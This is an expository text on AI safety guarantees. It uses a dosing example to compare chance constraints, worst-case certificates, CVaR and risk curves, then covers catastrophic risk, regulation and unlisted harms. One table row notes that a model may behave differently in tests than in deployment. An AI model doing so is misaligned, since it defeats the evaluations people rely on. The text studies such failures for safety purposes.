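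A monitor can compare observations with the world model's predictions and raise an alarm before many people are harmed. Suppose a hospital measures each new patient's sensitivity and calculates how many times more likely the data so far would be with a mean of 1.5 than with the original mean of 1. The monitor raises an alarm if this ratio reaches 100. If the mean is still 1, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. If the mean has risen to 1.5, the alarm typically comes after about 50 patients, two or three of whom would be harmed at a dose of 0.217. A monitor that recorded only whether each patient was harmed would need about 130 patients, around six of whom would be harmed.

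The monitor works best when it tracks a quantity that changes before harm becomes common, and when its designers know what kind of change to look for. Otherwise it can be too slow. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring detected a shift with a severity of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. The system also needs a safe response to an alarm, such as switching to the kind of verified backup that Dalrymple and colleagues call for.

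### Failures that worst-case certificates share

Many of these problems don't affect a worst-case certificate, because it doesn't depend on how cases arise within the uncertainty set. A developer can also try any number of policies, because a valid proof for the last one doesn't depend on how many others failed.

| What goes wrong | Sampled certificate | Worst-case certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases within the known range become more common | Can fail | Holds |
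| An adversary picks a case within the known range | Can fail | Holds |
| The developer reuses the test cases while tuning | Can fail | Holds |
| The model behaves differently in tests | Can fail | Holds if the proof covers the model's behaviour on every input |
| New cases fall outside the known range | Can fail | Gives no protection in those cases |
| The simulator or the function $f$ is wrong | Can fail | Can fail |

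A worst-case certificate can remain true while the risk rises. For example, a dose of 0.1 is safe for everyone with a sensitivity of at most 10. If sensitivity is exponentially distributed with mean 1, about one patient in 22,000 exceeds that limit. If the mean rises to 2, about one in 150 does.

People's reactions can also push $\delta$ out of the uncertainty set, so the set has to include everything they might do in response to the decision. An optimizer can exploit errors in the set just as it exploits errors in a simulator. For example, the largest dose that passes the worst-case test is $1/D$, which harms any patient even slightly more sensitive than $D$. A modeller who keeps shrinking the set until a useful decision passes is doing much the same thing as a developer who tunes a policy on the cases used to test it.

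## Is the probability of violation the right quantity to limit?

Even a certificate that stays valid after deployment can limit the wrong quantity, because a chance constraint counts every violation equally, however serious it is. In the dosing example, a patient who gets 1% more than the safe amount and a patient who gets a hundred times the safe amount each count as one violation. The constraint also doesn't account for which patients are harmed or whether the harm can be undone.

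### Average loss in the worst cases

Investors have the same problem with value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Value-at-risk doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) recommend instead controlling conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst $\varepsilon$ share of cases. Nemirovski and Shapiro used CVaR as a convex stand-in for a chance constraint, but a decision-maker who cares about severity can also limit CVaR for its own sake.

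Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that, for continuously distributed losses,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(x)=\min_a\left\{a+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x,\delta)-a,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The value of $a$ that achieves the minimum is the value-at-risk, so one calculation gives both.

In the dosing example, the loss is $x\delta-1$, so the CVaR dose depends on the average sensitivity of the most sensitive 1% of patients. If $\delta$ is exponential with mean 1, the expected value of $\max(\delta-a,0)$ is $e^{-a}$. The CVaR of $\delta$ is then the minimum of $a+e^{-a}/\varepsilon$ over $a$, which is $\ln(1/\varepsilon)+1$, reached at $a=\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give the general rule that the CVaR of an exponential variable is its quantile plus its mean. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, the most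 sensitive 1% of patients have sensitivities above 4.61, with an average of 5.61. The CVaR dose is therefore $1/5.61\approx0.178$, as found earlier, compared with 0.217 under the chance constraint.

Ignoring severity can also reward concentrating risk. Lecture notes from Lehigh University describe two $100 bonds that each default with probability 4%. If the defaults are independent, the probability of at least one is $1-0.96^2$, or about 7.8%. An investor who accepts a 5% risk of any loss may therefore put $200 into one of the bonds but may not split the money between them. CVaR favours splitting, because the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $160 with one bond and about $103 with two.

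### How severity can rule out every dose

Under the power law $\mathbb{P}\{\delta>t\}=1/t$, the average sensitivity is infinite, so a CVaR limit permits only $x=0$. Norton and colleagues show that CVaR is infinite for every power law with an exponent of 1 or less. The chance constraint allowed a dose of 0.01, but limiting CVaR, which accounts for severity, leads back to the do-nothing solution.

With an exponent of 2 instead of 1, the CVaR limit only halves the dose, from 0.1 to 0.05. Deo and Murthy (2025) prove a general version of this pattern in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*. For light tails, the relative loss in the objective from using CVaR instead of a chance constraint vanishes as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. For power laws with a finite mean, a constant factor remains, and it is larger for heavier tails. In their distribution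 network example, CVaR required supply capacities about 12% higher than the chance constraint did when demand had a light tail, and about 93% higher when demand followed a power law with an exponent of 3.

The average is infinite because the formula treats harm as unlimited, but an overdose can do no more harm than kill the patient. Suppose an overdose stops getting worse at ten times the safe amount. Replacing $x\delta$ with $\min(x\delta,10)$ then makes the CVaR finite and a small dose possible.

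| What the rule limits, with $\varepsilon=1\%$ | Dose, exponential | Dose, power law |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an overdose | 0.217 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, with harm capped at ten times the safe amount | 0.178 | 0.002 |
| CVaR, with unlimited harm | 0.178 | 0 |

*Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) points out that multiplying the constraint in each case by a different positive number leaves a chance constraint unchanged but can change the CVaR solution. A designer who uses CVaR therefore has to decide how much worse one harm is than another. A chance constraint requires no such comparison, but only because it treats all harms as equal.

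That is reasonable when the harm either happens or doesn't. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a method for planning robot movements, shows that for harm of this kind a CVaR limit is a chance constraint with a smaller $\varepsilon$. If a death counts as 1 and survival as 0, the average over the worst 1% of patients is the probability of death divided by 1%. Limiting this average to 0.1 is the same as limiting the probability of death to 0.1%.

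CVaR also lets some patients' safety margins offset other patients' overdoses. At a dose of 0.178, about 63% of the most sensitive 1% of patients are still safe, and their unused margins exactly offset the overdoses of the other 37%. A doctor may object that one patient's margin doesn't help another. An integrated chance constraint avoids this offsetting because it limits the expected size of the overdose and counts every safe patient as zero. But it also permits only $x=0$ under the power law if harm has no cap.

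### How an optimizer uses the permitted risk

A regulator who sets a limit of 1% may expect most systems to stay well below it. An optimizer usually goes up to the limit, because it can use any remaining risk to improve the objective. In the dosing example, the benefit grows with the dose, so the system raises the dose until exactly 1% of patients come to harm.

Deo and Murthy turn this into an algorithm that starts from a cautious CVaR solution and scales back its caution until the violation probability reaches $\varepsilon$. They prove that this always improves the objective under their assumptions. The same step would raise the dose from 0.178 to 0.217 and the share of patients harmed from 0.37% to 1%. This removes needless caution if the planner wanted only to satisfy the chance constraint, but a planner who chose CVaR to prevent severe overdoses would lose that protection.

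The optimizer takes less risk than the limit allows if something else limits the decision first. For example, if a dose above 0.15 brings no further benefit, the system stops there, with a risk of about 0.13%. The designer can also penalize risk below the limit. If the penalty for each percentage point of risk equals the benefit of 0.1 units of dose, the best dose is about 0.172 and the risk is about 0.3%.

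Minimizing cost also determines where the failures occur. In the earlier example of a clinic that may run short of an antidote on 1% of days, one of its two antidotes might be cheaper. The clinic would then minimize its cost by always stocking the cheaper one, so the patients who need the other would never get it. Choosing at random each day would cost more but would share the shortages between the two groups.

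### Average and individual risk

At a dose of 0.217, every patient with a sensitivity above 4.61 will be harmed and everyone else is safe. The risk averages 1% across patients, but once a patient's sensitivity is known, their own risk is either 0% or 100%.

A stricter requirement limits the risk within each group of patients:

$$\mathbb{P}\{f(x,\delta)>0\mid\text{group }g\}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every group } g .$$

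Suppose sensitivity is exponentially distributed, with mean 1 for 90% of patients and mean 2 for the other 10%. A 1% limit on the average risk allows everyone a dose of about 0.18, which harms 0.4% of the larger group and 6.4% of the smaller one. A 1% limit for each group lowers the common dose to 0.109. If the doctor can tell the groups apart, the larger group can receive 0.217 and the smaller one 0.109 without exceeding either limit.

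Dividing patients into ever smaller groups leads back to the worst-case rule. If everyone in a group has the same sensitivity, the group's risk at a given dose is either 0 or 1. Any risk limit below 1 therefore requires the dose to be safe for everyone in the group, and if sensitivity can be arbitrarily high, no positive dose is safe for every group. An individual guarantee is useful mainly when doses can differ between patients, or when chance still affects the outcome once the doctor knows a patient's sensitivity.

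Defenders of the average guarantee can reply that nobody knows in advance which patients are sensitive, so each patient faces a 1% risk given what is known, and may reasonably accept it in exchange for treatment. This reply is much weaker if an affordable blood test could identify the people at risk. It also weakens when treatment is repeated, because the first injury shows which patients need a lower dose. If chance alone caused the harm, with a 1% risk at each dose, about 63% of patients would be injured at least once in 100 doses, whereas a fixed sensitivity would injure the same 1% every time. The average number of injuries per dose is the same in both cases, but those caused by a fixed sensitivity are easier to prevent.

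### Catastrophes that nobody can undo

A hospital can learn from an overdose and change its policy. After a catastrophe that kills everyone, there are no later cases, so a long-run failure rate provides little reassurance. People disagree about how to make decisions when the possible harm is this large and permanent.

Expected-value reasoning multiplies each outcome's value by its probability. If an action brings a benefit $B$ but causes a loss $L$ with probability $p$, it is worth taking only when

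$$p<\frac{B}{L}.$$

Suppose an AI system would save 10,000 lives but might kill all eight billion people. If every life counts equally, the break-even probability is $10{,}000/(8\times10^9)$, or about 1.25 in a million. Counting future generations would make it lower. This method is attractive because it derives the risk level from the stakes and includes the people who die if the system does nothing.

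Critics object that nobody can measure $p$ at such a level, but a defender can answer that a range is often enough. The system passes if every credible estimate is below one in ten million and fails if every one is above one in 100,000. The method is inconclusive when the range includes the break-even point, which is quite possible for a new technology. If the possible loss has no limit, a remote possibility can also determine the result by itself, just as the power law made every positive dose unacceptable under CVaR.

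The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and applying it requires no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would presumably take the second.

John Rawls, who used maximin in a theory of justice, thought it suited only situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable disaster could block any action.

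Economists have objected that maximin implies infinite aversion to risk, because it requires giving up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of a worse outcome. This objection is strong when the chance is known to be slight, but maximin is meant for situations in which nobody knows how large the chance is. Milton Friedman denied that such situations exist, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Jon Elster replied that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

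A more practical objection is that complete ignorance is rare. An analyst may know that a risk lies between 1% and 5% without knowing where in that range. The decision-maker can then take the worst case over only the probabilities in that range, as in a chance constraint over an ambiguity set. Maximin can also be so expensive that a society that spent whatever was necessary to remove one conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left to prevent more likely disasters.

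Rawls's condition about gains is the hardest to meet for powerful AI. If a system might cure common diseases, refusing to use it gives up a great deal. Inaction may also have a catastrophic worst case, such as a pandemic the system could have stopped, and then maximin does not clearly favour doing nothing. Maximin is most convincing when a safer system could deliver nearly the same benefits.

Others hold that no probability of certain harms is acceptable. On this view, a developer has no right to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it, however large the expected benefit. But nearly every action has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, so a literal limit of zero would forbid nearly everything.

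The best reply is to forbid particular causes of catastrophe instead of every possible chance of one. The FAA's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe already works like this. A rule for AI could likewise require proof that a system's software blocks every known way for it to release a pathogen. Some risk would remain from causes that nobody had thought of, but nobody would have knowingly accepted it in exchange for a benefit. Limiting the ban to particular causes makes zero tolerance workable, although it still forbids some valuable actions that would almost certainly have been safe.

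### Who chooses the risk level

No theorem determines how much risk people should accept. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could mandate a "societal risk curve", which sets how often harmful events of each size may occur in a year. Such a curve amounts to a chance constraint for each level of severity:

$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{harm greater than } s\}\le\varepsilon(s)\quad\text{for each level } s .$$

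In the dosing example, a regulator might let 1% of patients exceed the safe amount but only 0.01% exceed twice that amount. Under the exponential model with mean 1, the second limit makes no difference, because both limits allow doses up to 0.217. Under the power law, the second limit lowers the maximum dose from 0.01 to 0.0002. Unlike the CVaR limit, it still allows a positive dose. Any finite list of positive limits does too, because the probability of exceeding each level approaches zero as the dose does. A risk curve can therefore take severity into account without adding up harms of different sizes.

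Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set its risk criteria by collective deliberation. They argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier. A developer has to list the assumptions behind a safety claim, and regulators and the public can then challenge them.

People deliberating over acceptable risk must still decide whose preferences count and how much. The people who benefit from a system may not be those it endangers, and a majority might accept a 1% risk that falls on a minority. Ammann's thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme treats this as an open research problem and calls for ways to let diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks, and for bargaining methods that can combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known.

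Rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do instead of for the probability of harm. For example, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, as Dalrymple and colleagues described them in 2024, covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with other tools, or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. The description doesn't give a number for "substantially".

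California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, includes numerical severity thresholds in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But it sets no maximum probability, and large developers define their own capability thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, are likewise expected to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

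A capability threshold is easier to test than a very small probability. A developer can check whether a model helps novices plan an attack without estimating how many people will attempt one. But passing such a test doesn't show how much risk remains, so the threshold can't replace $\varepsilon$ in a safety guarantee.

### Harms that nobody has listed

All these rules assume that someone can describe the harms to be limited. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is often impossible for frontier AI. When a new drug may damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often it occurs. With frontier AI, analysts can't list all the relevant events. This goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, where only the probabilities are unknown.

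Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. A certificate can cover only harms that someone has written into the specification. Suppose a verifier limits the total probability of the listed catastrophes to one in a million, while the unlisted ones have a total probability of one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1,000 times the certified limit, even though the certificate is correct for everything it covers.

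To leave fewer catastrophes unimagined, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would work independently and repeat the process. Insurers already do something similar under the US terrorism insurance programme. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Working through the details could also calm exaggerated fears, because an underwriter may find that a frightening story depends on several unlikely steps.

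The process can add harms to the list, but it can't show that the list is complete, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that some deep ambiguity would remain. The underwriters' figures for events that have never happened are also judgments, not measured frequencies. They may be good enough to compare precautions but not to certify a limit of one in a million.

A worst-case rule has the same gap. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an alternative, which is to write conservative specifications that are sufficient for safety without describing every harm. For example, a specification might require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. A dosing system could similarly be limited to a short list of approved doses, with no internet access or control over other equipment. That would block many harms that nobody had thought to list, but also any useful action that needs wider access.
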